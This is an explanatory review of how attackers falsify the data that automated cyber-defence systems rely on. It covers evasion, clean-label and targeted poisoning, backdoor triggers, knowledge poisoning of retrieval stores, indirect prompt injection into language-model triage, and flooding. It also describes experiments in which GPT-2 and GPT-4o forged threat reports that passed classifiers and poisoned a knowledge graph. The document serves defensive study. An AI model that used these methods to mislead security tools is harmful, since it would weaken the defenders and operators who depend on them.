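# Deepfakes, synthetic text and poisoned data as attacks on automated cyber-defence systems

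## How automated cyber-defence systems use data, and how that data can be falsified

An automated cyber-defence system is software that classifies, ranks or acts on security data with little or no human review of each item. Examples include spam filters, antivirus engines and network intrusion detectors. Newer tools use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it, to summarise alerts or decide which ones a person should see. These systems rely largely on data that outsiders supply, including the attackers they are meant to stop. An attacker writes the malicious email, chooses its attachment and generates the network traffic that follows. An attacker can also publish a false warning about a software flaw or submit a deepfake to an identity check. A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to pass as a real recording of a person.

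Attackers have long falsified this data. Early examples include attacks on spam filters in 2004 and, in 2006, on software that wrote signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes as NIST AI 100-2. Language models and voice cloning have since made convincing forgeries cheap to produce.

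### The path of one attachment

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email with an invoice attached. The mail server stores the message, its headers and the file. If the clerk opens the file, sensors on the computer and the network record which programs start, which domain names the computer looks up and which addresses it contacts. The records go into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores them in searchable form. The security operations centre, the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems and handle alerts, relies on this store.

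Whoever sends traffic to a network writes much of the data that its defence system stores. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, email headers, domain names, attempted usernames and the text a browser uses to identify itself among the fields that an attacker can choose. An attacker can put false data in the logs without breaking in, because the defender records these fields on purpose.

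Next, a trained model scores the file. It learned from earlier files labelled "malicious" or "harmless". Outsiders supplied many of those too, and attackers can upload files to the platforms where security companies gather samples. The system also checks the sender's domain and the file's fingerprint against threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their tools and software flaws that organisations share to help others defend themselves. Some of this comes from official databases and some from social media, blogs and forums. Unchecked sources are attractive because they are fast. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites earlier work that found posts about software flaws appeared on Twitter up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed them.

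Some newer systems rely even more on stored records. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which a language model judges each network connection after retrieving the most similar ones from a store of labelled past traffic. Such a store may include external feeds and notes that security teams share, so outsiders can sometimes add to it.

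If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert and triage begins. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that at the first level, a person or an automated system either closes the alert or escalates it for deeper analysis, and that a closed alert may never get a second look. Many alerts come from rules that correctly matched a suspicious pattern, and only local knowledge shows that the activity was legitimate. The person or system doing the triage reads the same logs as the detection system, and these still contain the attacker's text.

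The system might then respond by quarantining the message, blocking the domain or cutting the clerk's computer off from the network. In Apurba and colleagues' design, a fixed playbook determines the action for each label. The system blocks an exploit, slows down a denial-of-service attack, or logs a reconnaissance scan and alerts someone. People can override the playbook, but by default a wrong label produces a wrong action.

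Finally, the system's verdict feeds back into its training. Normal activity changes over time, and a detector that is never retrained becomes less accurate, so operators retrain it on data from the running system. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors in industrial plants, and Shafee and colleagues describe security teams whose ratings of past items help retrain the models that select new ones. The invoice that an attacker sends today may therefore become training data next month.

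### Where each attack enters

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen and what the attacker controls. Attacks during training change what a model learns, while attacks during deployment leave the model unchanged and work through its inputs.

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. With the invoice, the attacker alters the file until its score falls below the threshold. This is harder than altering a photograph, because small changes to pixels don't break an image, but the altered file must still work. Evasion can also produce the opposite error, a false positive. Shafee and colleagues use the term for irrelevant text that a classifier mistakes for security news.

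In data poisoning, an attacker puts chosen examples or labels into a model's training data so that the trained model makes errors. Someone who uploads a file to a sample-sharing platform usually cannot label it, because antivirus signatures or other outside methods do that afterwards. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label". Routine performance checks tend to reveal poisoning that degrades a model overall, but poisoning that targets a few chosen files may barely change the measured performance. Vassilev and colleagues call this targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

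A backdoor is a learned flaw that makes a model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker usually plants examples containing the trigger in the training data, then sends a malicious file that contains it. In the NIST taxonomy, this is the only attack that requires control of both the training data and the later input. Tests on ordinary files are unlikely to expose the backdoor because those files lack the trigger. An attacker can also avoid tampering with the organisation's training data by offering it a model that already contains the backdoor.

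Knowledge poisoning means planting false records in a data store that a system consults when making decisions. The attack doesn't require retraining the system, so a false record can take effect at the next lookup. Prompt injection means placing text in the data a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to examine through the same channel, and nothing in the format reliably separates them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form. They call the injection indirect when the text arrives through a document or log entry instead of the user's own request. In the invoice example, an attacker could inject instructions at triage if a language model reads the file or the logs around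 it.

In a flooding attack, the attacker sends so many plausible false items that defenders miss the real ones. The attack targets the queue at the alert stage and the people who work through it. The NIST taxonomy has no separate entry for flooding, though flooding resembles what it calls an availability breakdown.

Shafee and colleagues argue that one of these attacks can lead to another. A false item that evades the classifier reaches the analysts' dashboard. Enough such items create a flood, and any that an analyst confirms by mistake can enter the training data. The researchers rate evasion as the least demanding of the three for an attacker and poisoning as the most demanding, partly because a poisoned text must get past a human reader. The ranking assumes this human check, which is missing when a team retrains on a machine's verdicts.

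Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, they have little or none, and may only be able to submit items and see how the model classifies them. Defenders can usually learn more about real attackers from black-box results, and can use white-box results to gauge how severe an attack could be.

### Made by a machine, true, or harmful

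A detector may check whether an item is machine-made, true or harmful. An item can easily have one of these properties without the others.

An honest supplier might use a language model to write the note that accompanies an invoice. A detector of machine-written text could correctly flag the note even though it is true and the file is safe. A criminal who takes over the supplier's mailbox could resend last month's genuine note with a malicious file. If a person wrote that note and its contents are true, checks for machine-written text and false claims would give no warning. A rival could also write a forum post falsely claiming that the supplier's domain spreads malware. The post contains no code for a scanner to find, but a mail filter that relies on it will block the supplier.

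Researchers do not always distinguish false text from machine-written text. Shafee and colleagues note that researchers typically label machine-written text "fake" and human-written text "real". They instead define fake text as false or misleading security information, which humans can also write. One classifier they examine tests whether a text concerns security, so a genuine notice of a software flaw passes, and so does a copy that falsely adds that no patch exists.

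Provenance, a checkable record of where data came from and who changed it, mostly helps establish whether the data is authentic. It can show that a report really came from a particular company, but the company may still be wrong.

### Measuring errors when attacks are rare

Research on detectors commonly uses four measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or genuine items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The fourth measure, AUC, is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the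 detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision, unlike the other three measures, depends on how common attacks are. On a network with 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 99 of the malicious events. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

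| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%, so about 99 in every 100 alerts are false, even though the detector's AUC must be at least 0.98. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 840 hours a day. For half the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.01%.

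Neglecting this effect is the base-rate fallacy, which Apurba and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising for intrusion detection. Accuracy hides the problem. The detector in the example classifies 99% of events correctly, while a program that labels every event harmless classifies 99.99% correctly and detects no attacks. In the traffic data that Apurba and colleagues use, where attacks are far more common than in the example, such a program still scores 97.47%.

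The arithmetic also shows why flooding works. If an outsider adds 10,000 harmless items that the detector flags, the queue roughly doubles and precision drops to about 0.5%, even though the model has not changed.

### How much triage language models do

A queue like that gives security teams a strong reason to automate triage. However, non-vendor evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that most teams used language models as assistants and left the decisions to people. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. As practitioners delegated more, their worry shifted from false alarms to missed attacks. Interviewees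 also repeatedly raised prompt injection and data poisoning, which were not on the researchers' list of risks to discuss.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) gives broader figures, from 444 practitioners. AI or machine learning was a defined part of operations for 36%, and another 43% used it outside any defined workflow. SANS is a training institute and the survey had sponsors. The question also covered every kind of machine learning, so the share of teams that let a language model close alerts alone is probably much smaller. Records of actual use support this, though they are older and come from a single organisation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, cites a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31%, concerned what a command meant, and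 the analysts mainly wanted help making sense of data.

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from an attack. Five common agent designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and decide a verdict, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, or 7, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, about 12 of them needlessly. If the same error rates held for the 10,098 alerts in the example above, people would have about 213 left to read each day, 96 of them from real attacks.

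These results may well not hold elsewhere. In this test, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a simple filter that escalated only those two alert types would have beaten the new design. A quieter intrusion would also leave fewer records to find. When searches around an attack alert returned no records, four of the five common designs each wrongly closed at least 88% of such alerts.

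## False threat reports written by language models

Much threat intelligence starts as ordinary prose, such as a security company's description of how a criminal group works, a journalist's account of a break-in, or a researcher's warning about a software flaw. A program then turns the text into records that other tools can look up. A forged report might lead defenders to blame the wrong group, patch the wrong product or investigate an attack that never happened. Before language models, each forgery needed a writer who knew the subject well enough to imitate a real report.

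Confirmed attacks of this kind rarely become public, as Shafee and colleagues point out, but cruder fabrications are common. Criminals on web forums repeatedly claim large data thefts and offer "fresh" data that turns out to be invented or copied from old leaks. News sites and intelligence feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone has checked them. Researchers know about machine-written threat reports mainly from experiments, although software maintainers have since received large numbers of invented vulnerability reports.

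### One false sentence about SolarWinds

*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The version used had 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. It contained little information about security, so the researchers trained it further on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 records from public vulnerability databases and 500 technical reports on attack groups. Given the first sentence of a genuine text, the model then wrote a continuation of up to 500 words.

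The continuations mixed correct and incorrect details. In one, the model described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian and added details that were partly right. In another, it named the correct product for a known flaw but gave the wrong version and type of attack.

The researchers then fed a forged text to a system that fills a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as "this campaign used this technique". One model picks out the names of campaigns, tools and techniques, and another estimates which of them are linked, but neither checks whether a statement is true.

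The researchers used the example of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a widely used network management product. The graph already contained correct entries for the attack, including Orion as a tool and malicious code as a technique. To forge a report, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with a genuine headline about a malicious domain that had become a "killswitch", a means of shutting the malware down. GPT-2 falsely described the killswitch as an online service and invented a user who clicks an icon to connect a page to a target. The system labelled the clicking and the connecting as attack techniques and linked both to SolarWinds.

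After that, a query for campaigns in which someone clicks an icon returned SolarWinds. A query for the techniques used in the SolarWinds attack returned four, two from genuine reports and two from the forged sentence, and nothing in the results distinguished them. An analyst who wrote detection rules from that list would look for clicks that played no part in the attack. Any alerting tool that drew on the graph would have the same error.

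Ranade and colleagues call this data poisoning, but it involved no retraining and is therefore knowledge poisoning in the sense used here.

The experiment shows that such a system will store whatever text it receives, but not how easily an outsider could get text into it, since the researchers supplied the forgeries themselves and kept them offline. They also didn't choose the false facts, which were whatever GPT-2 happened to produce. Ranade and colleagues suggest that an attacker could substitute chosen network addresses or program names so that a defence system came to treat them as harmless, but they left that for later work.

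### Whether professionals noticed

Ranade and colleagues also asked ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters, with an average of 15 years' experience, to sort genuine texts from forged ones. Each person judged 28 genuine and 28 forged texts, for a total of 560 judgements, and could not use a search engine.

| | Accepted as true | Rejected as fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
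| Forged texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |

The professionals were right 266 times out of 560, or 47.5%. Ranade and colleagues give this percentage but also state an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match their counts. The lower figure equals 206 divided by 560, so it apparently omits the 60 forgeries that people correctly rejected. An accuracy of 36.8% would mean that the forgeries had systematically misled the experts, whereas 47.5% is about what they would have achieved by guessing.

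Participants accepted 79% of the forgeries and 74% of the genuine texts, but with ten people that gap could easily be chance. They had only the wording to go on, and it evidently didn't help them tell forged from genuine. At work they could have looked up APT41 and found the error within a minute, so the test probably overstates how often a careful analyst would fall for such a text. The same may not be true of a hurried analyst or a program that doesn't look anything up.

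Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result from a later test in *GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms*. They gave ten practitioners 30 short items, half of them forged with a newer and much larger model than GPT-2. The practitioners correctly judged whether an item was forged 58.7% of the time. The test is too small to settle much, as the researchers acknowledge, but it gives no reason to rely on readers to spot forgeries by their prose.

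### From a fake post to a retrained classifier

Shafee and colleagues studied systems that select what to analyse from a large stream of public posts. They combined the designs of published systems into a five-stage pipeline. The pipeline first collects posts, blogs, company reports and vulnerability records. Models then analyse the text, and in the simplest case a classifier discards everything that isn't about security. An analyst confirms or rejects the remaining items on a dashboard. A scoring stage ranks the confirmed threats by severity and urgency. In the last stage, which the researchers call actionability, security teams search the results, connect them to known attack groups and return confirmed items to the classifier as new training data.

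A post that the classifier rejects goes no further, so flooding and poisoning both depend on evasion at the second stage.

The researchers attacked a specialised classifier that an earlier team had trained to find security posts on Twitter. They used 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 concerned security. For each security tweet, GPT-4o wrote a version that kept the sentence pattern and a few telling words but changed the subject. One example is a "system upgrade" notice with a reference number that resembles a vulnerability identifier and the abbreviation RCE, which normally means "remote code execution" but here stands for a harmless configuration feature. The researchers repeated the test with excerpts from 400 longer threat reports and also tried GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini as classifiers. The table gives the share of these fakes that each classifier accepted as security text.

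| Classifier | Tweets, first version | Tweets, refined version | Report excerpts | Longer excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

GPT-4o accepted three quarters of the refined fake reports it had written. All three models seem to have relied heavily on vocabulary and format, the specialised one most of all.

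The 97% figure somewhat overstates the attack's success. Three analysts had first thrown out 1,340 of the 11,074 fakes because they didn't resemble security text. Of the 9,734 that remained, 9,402 passed. That is 85% of all 11,074, which may be closer to what an attacker without a screening panel could expect. The researchers also refined their instructions to GPT-4o by testing the results on the classifier they were attacking. A real attacker might not be able to do this, but 87% of the fakes passed before any refinement, so the advantage was modest.

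A bigger problem is that the classifier sorts posts by topic, not truth, so an attacker with a false security report doesn't need to evade it. Shafee and colleagues measured how easily irrelevant text can pass for security news, which attackers could use to clutter a dashboard or spoil training data. Their 97% figure does not measure the success of false threat reports, which a better topic classifier would not stop.

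To test flooding, the researchers generated many variants of real security tweets. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each tweet ten times, and the classifier accepted 88% of the resulting 110,740 texts. A simpler program swapped the names of companies, products and types of attack between tweets, and the classifier accepted 82% of its 23,547 texts. Fact-checking would not remove the paraphrases, because a reworded true warning is still true. Grouping near-duplicates before they reach the dashboard might help more. The test shows that a flood of such texts would get past the classifier, but nobody measured whether it would cause analysts to miss real threats.

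### How many false labels it took

To test poisoning, Shafee and colleagues took the 9,402 fakes that had passed, labelled them as security posts and added them to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. They tracked its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low value for either measure lowers the score. The shares of false labels in the table are calculated as if all 11,074 genuine security tweets were in the training data. If the researchers held some back for testing, the true shares were higher.

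| Fakes added so far | Share of "security" labels that were false | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1,500 | 12% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4,500 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 35% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 7,242 | 40% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 8,734 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 9,402 | 46% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The fall from 0.93 to 0.57 is large, but it took a large share of false examples to produce it. The classifier still scored 0.90 when almost three in ten of its "security" examples were false. It deteriorated badly only as the false share approached half, and a team would have other chances to notice that nearly half of its confirmed threats were false. Crude poisoning of this sort looks slow and laborious. An attacker who wanted the classifier to overlook one product or one group might need far fewer examples, and the damage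 would hardly change the overall F1 score, but Shafee and colleagues didn't test that kind of attack.

The row for the fifth round, with 7,242 fakes added, contains an error. It lists 750 missed security tweets and a recall of 0.77, but the other rounds imply that the test set had about 11,000 security tweets. Missing 750 of those would give a recall of about 0.93, while a recall of 0.77 would mean about 2,500 misses. The stated scores fit the steady decline better than the count does, so the trend probably holds.

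The human check is the weakest part of the experiment. In the pipeline, an analyst has to confirm an item before it becomes training data. In the experiment, the same three analysts who had screened the fakes for resemblance also did this check. They knew the texts were fake, and they judged only whether each one looked like security news, not whether it described a real threat. An analyst working at a dashboard might well reject a post about a configuration feature. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the analysts to save resources and that this could bias the results.

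### Detecting forged reports

One way to catch forgeries is to train a classifier on labelled examples of genuine and forged text. Qian and colleagues extracted 50,615 short items from 5,381 genuine blogs and reports, had a language model write three forgeries of each, starting from the item's first 15 words, and trained a detector on the genuine and forged items. To test whether the detector generalised, they ran it on the 5,381 genuine blogs and reports and 4,982 forgeries by two other models, ERNIE and Qwen. It reached an F1 of 0.982 on the forgeries and 0.965 on the genuine texts.

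These scores are high, but a language model wrote every forgery and the genuine texts came from published human work, so the detector could have scored just as well by recognising machine-written prose without learning anything about false claims. The comparison results suggest that this explains much of its success. Two general detectors of machine-written text, not designed for cyber threats, reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.93 on the same forgeries. The threat-report detector's errors also fit this explanation. It accepted an invented story about hackers threatening to wreck national power systems within 72 hours, and it rejected a genuine report that was vague. It might therefore pass false reports written by people and block genuine ones that a language model helped to write.

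Even if the scores are accurate, many of the detector's warnings would be false where forgeries are rare. The detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine reports. Among 10,000 reports that included 100 forgeries, it would catch about 98 forgeries and flag about 376 genuine reports, so roughly four in five warnings would be false.

A different approach compares a report's claims with outside sources. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris, 2025) describes VeraCTI, a program that uses a language model to pick out a report's main claims and search the web for articles that support or contradict them. It also looks up any network addresses, file fingerprints and vulnerability numbers in public databases. The model uses the results to estimate how likely the report is to be misleading, and lists its reasons.

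The researchers tested VeraCTI on 150 reports. Fifty were genuine, language models had invented 50 from scratch, and the researchers had made the other 50 by altering genuine reports by hand, for example by exaggerating the severity of a flaw or replacing malicious addresses with harmless ones.

| Type of report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Wholly invented | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
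| Genuine but altered | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With 50 reports in each group, a single misjudged report changes recall by two percentage points, so the figures are rough. The order is still plausible, because other sources do not mention a wholly invented attack but do confirm most of the facts in an altered report. A capable forger would therefore alter a real report. VeraCTI also depends on a language model to weigh sources that disagree, and *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists conflicting sources as one cause of errors in such models.

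VeraCTI wrongly flagged about six of the 50 genuine reports. According to Janku and colleagues, these often described new threats that few other sources had covered yet. This is a problem because early warnings are the main reason to read social media and forums, and a rule that requires corroboration will hold back the earliest warnings along with the false ones. A sensible compromise might be to show uncorroborated reports to a person but not let them trigger an automatic block, though none of these experiments tested this.

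### Trusting the source instead

When nobody can yet confirm a claim, a system can still assess its source. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, proposed giving Reddit posts a reputation score before a threat intelligence system takes them in. Their method combines several models and uses labelled and unlabelled posts to learn which posts are credible.

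Mahlangu, January and colleagues, in *'Data Poisoning'*, object that a credibility score learned from data is vulnerable to the attack it is meant to prevent. If an attacker corrupts the training examples, the system will rate unreliable sources as reliable. They prefer to start with trusted sources, validate the data and then protect the cleaned collection against tampering. But they concede that this approach may not work if the poisoned data imitates trusted data, which language models do well.

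Shafee and colleagues note that fixed lists of trusted sources are hard to keep current, and that sources on them become outdated or fall into an attacker's hands. They suggest two checks but built neither. One looks at an account's age, posting habits and signs of automation, and the other compares its claims with structured databases of flaws and attack techniques.

Judging reports by the sender's reputation has one advantage over judging them by their prose, because an attacker can't quickly build a long record of reliable reporting. However, newcomers start with no reputation, and one of them may have found a serious flaw.

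### Exploit code that doesn't work

Exploit code, which uses a flaw to attack a system, can also be fake. On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw, now known as React2Shell, that let an attacker run code on some servers without logging in. Supposed exploits soon spread online, and Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, warned that many were fake. They worked only if a site's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, which the real flaw did not require.

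A team that tries a false exploit of this kind on its own server will see the attack fail and may conclude that the server is safe, or it may write a detection rule from the exploit and end up monitoring the wrong traffic. The flaw was real, and attackers were exploiting it within days of the announcement. Defenders can identify a false exploit by running it against a deliberately vulnerable copy of the software, where a genuine one should succeed.

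### The flood of reports to curl

The curl project has publicly documented in detail what happens when invented reports arrive in bulk. curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data, with billions of installations. Outsiders report suspected vulnerabilities to its maintainers, and each one the maintainers confirm gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws that automated scanners rely on. Their review therefore keeps invented flaws out of other people's defence systems. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for valid reports through HackerOne, a platform that connects outside researchers with software makers.

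Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually occupied several people. Most reports identified no security problem.

With language models, people can produce false reports with almost no effort. One example in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), attributed a vulnerability to a function that does not exist in curl. It included the record of a debugging session that never took place and described a crash that does not occur. A maintainer can check each of these details, but doing so takes time.

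LWN, a news site that covers free software, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the rewards. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. The reward programme ended on 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

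The senders apparently wanted money, and there is no sign that anyone was using the invented reports to hide a real attack. But the reports affected the people reading the queue in much the same way as deliberate flooding would.

Reports slowed when the project ended its rewards and moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It received only eight reports there in a month and confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), and new reports started arriving immediately.

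By October, Stenberg (2026) was reporting in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the end of rewards, because the AI tools improved over the same months. All of the several hundred reports that curl had recently received involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. A filter that rejected machine-written text would have rejected them all, including those that described real vulnerabilities. The October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and one was serious enough for the project to bring the release forward by several weeks.

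More accurate reports did not shorten the queue. The curl project received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026. It then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's summary, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Stenberg's slides list the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark among many projects under similar strain. They also quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, comparing the costs of scanning and review. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 in labour to review at 30 minutes each.

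Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) estimates that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high" severity. The change gives attackers slightly more time to use minor flaws before a fix is out. Stenberg accepts this risk because the maintainers could not keep up otherwise. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out rewards and asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-generated explanation.

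Most of the remaining mistakes are about how serious a bug is. On 5 November the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which it had asked to examine its code. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security consequences, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. Although 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, only 11% identified vulnerabilities, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. By 18 November the maintainers had yet to deal with eleven of the bugs, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if its findings remained this trivial.

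## Mislabelled files in the training data of malware detectors

Security companies collect suspicious files, like threat reports, from almost anyone who sends them. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, far more than people could examine. The labels used to train detectors therefore commonly come from other antivirus products.

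The best-known source of labels is VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus engines on any file a visitor uploads. Subscribers can download the files along with the verdicts, and people who build training sets count the verdicts as votes. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Jieshuai Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which labels a file malicious if about ten or more engines flag it and harmless if none or only a few do. EMBER, a widely used benchmark with data on 1.1 million Windows programs, took its labels from VirusTotal.

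The labels that researchers call "ground truth" come from votes by antivirus engines, and each vote is another program's verdict. An attacker can alter a file until enough engines change their verdicts, and the file then enters the training set with the wrong label. The vote is also less reliable when the engines are not independent, and for years many of them copied one another's verdicts.

### Copied verdicts

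In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to flag it as malware, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 engines flagged it, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files and added fake detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten. Kaspersky conceded that some of the detections probably came from overcautious engines and not from copying Kaspersky. Results for the ten files without fake detections could have shown how many, but the post doesn't include them.

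Product reviews gave antivirus companies a reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines ordered tests on hundreds of thousands of mostly unchecked files, so an engine that correctly ignored a harmless file looked worse than rivals that flagged it. Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint note by analysts at Kaspersky and its competitor ESET, adds that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed the service as a way to validate samples. When ten engines flagged a file, nine of the companies might have copied the detection from the tenth.

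### Attacks on antivirus companies

On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three harmless programs, including an installer for a Brother printer. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. A day earlier, someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of antivirus companies' own detection patterns. The systems took the files for disguised malware and wrote a signature from them, but the signature matched harmless code also found in genuine programs.

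The sender continued to upload files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, count about 300 of these files in March and April, then about 2,000 junk files from late April. None had been found on a customer's computer, but many companies passed them on and flagged them. Two reached the August test set of AV-Test, an institute that compares antivirus products. Microsoft's researchers assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses. They added a check for crafted files, tightened one type of signature and asked companies to state the source of the samples they share.

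The Reuters article *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, August 2015) reported that two former employees accused Kaspersky of running such attacks against competitors for more than ten years, partly to punish copying. Kaspersky denied it and said that someone had tricked its own products in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. It told SecurityWeek that the 2010 test, which it had made public, was a one-time experiment with harmless files. Krebs on Security (2015) found that Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web had run similar experiments.

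The accusation against Kaspersky rests on two anonymous sources, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, according to the Reuters report that iTnews republished as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. There is much better evidence that the attacks happened than of who carried them out. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, and a former AVG executive recalled about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, the last in early 2013. By 2015, security executives said false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept competitors' verdicts.

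A more recent case appears in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had turned one sample into many variants with a program that rewrites code, then uploaded them to VirusTotal. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, some of the variants wouldn't run, but engines still assigned them to the ransomware family. The entry classes this as poisoning, although it doesn't identify any model that learned from the files or any malware that escaped detection as a result.

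Crafted files have reached antivirus companies and been mislabelled, and in 2013 this disrupted customers' computers. None of these cases shows that planted files later caused a machine-learning detector to miss real malware. The evidence for that effect comes from laboratory experiments.

### Changing the label but hardly the file

Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, which are short patterns found in known malware. A machine-learning detector combines many features of a whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs, what text it contains and which system functions it uses. A tiny change to a file can break a signature match, or create one, while leaving those features almost unchanged.

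Jieshuai Yang and colleagues exploited this difference. When an engine changes its verdict on a slightly altered file, the learning detector receives what appears to be the original file with the opposite label. After enough of these near-copies, it learns the wrong label for the original too. The attack can hide malware or make a detector flag a harmless program, which the researchers call defamation.

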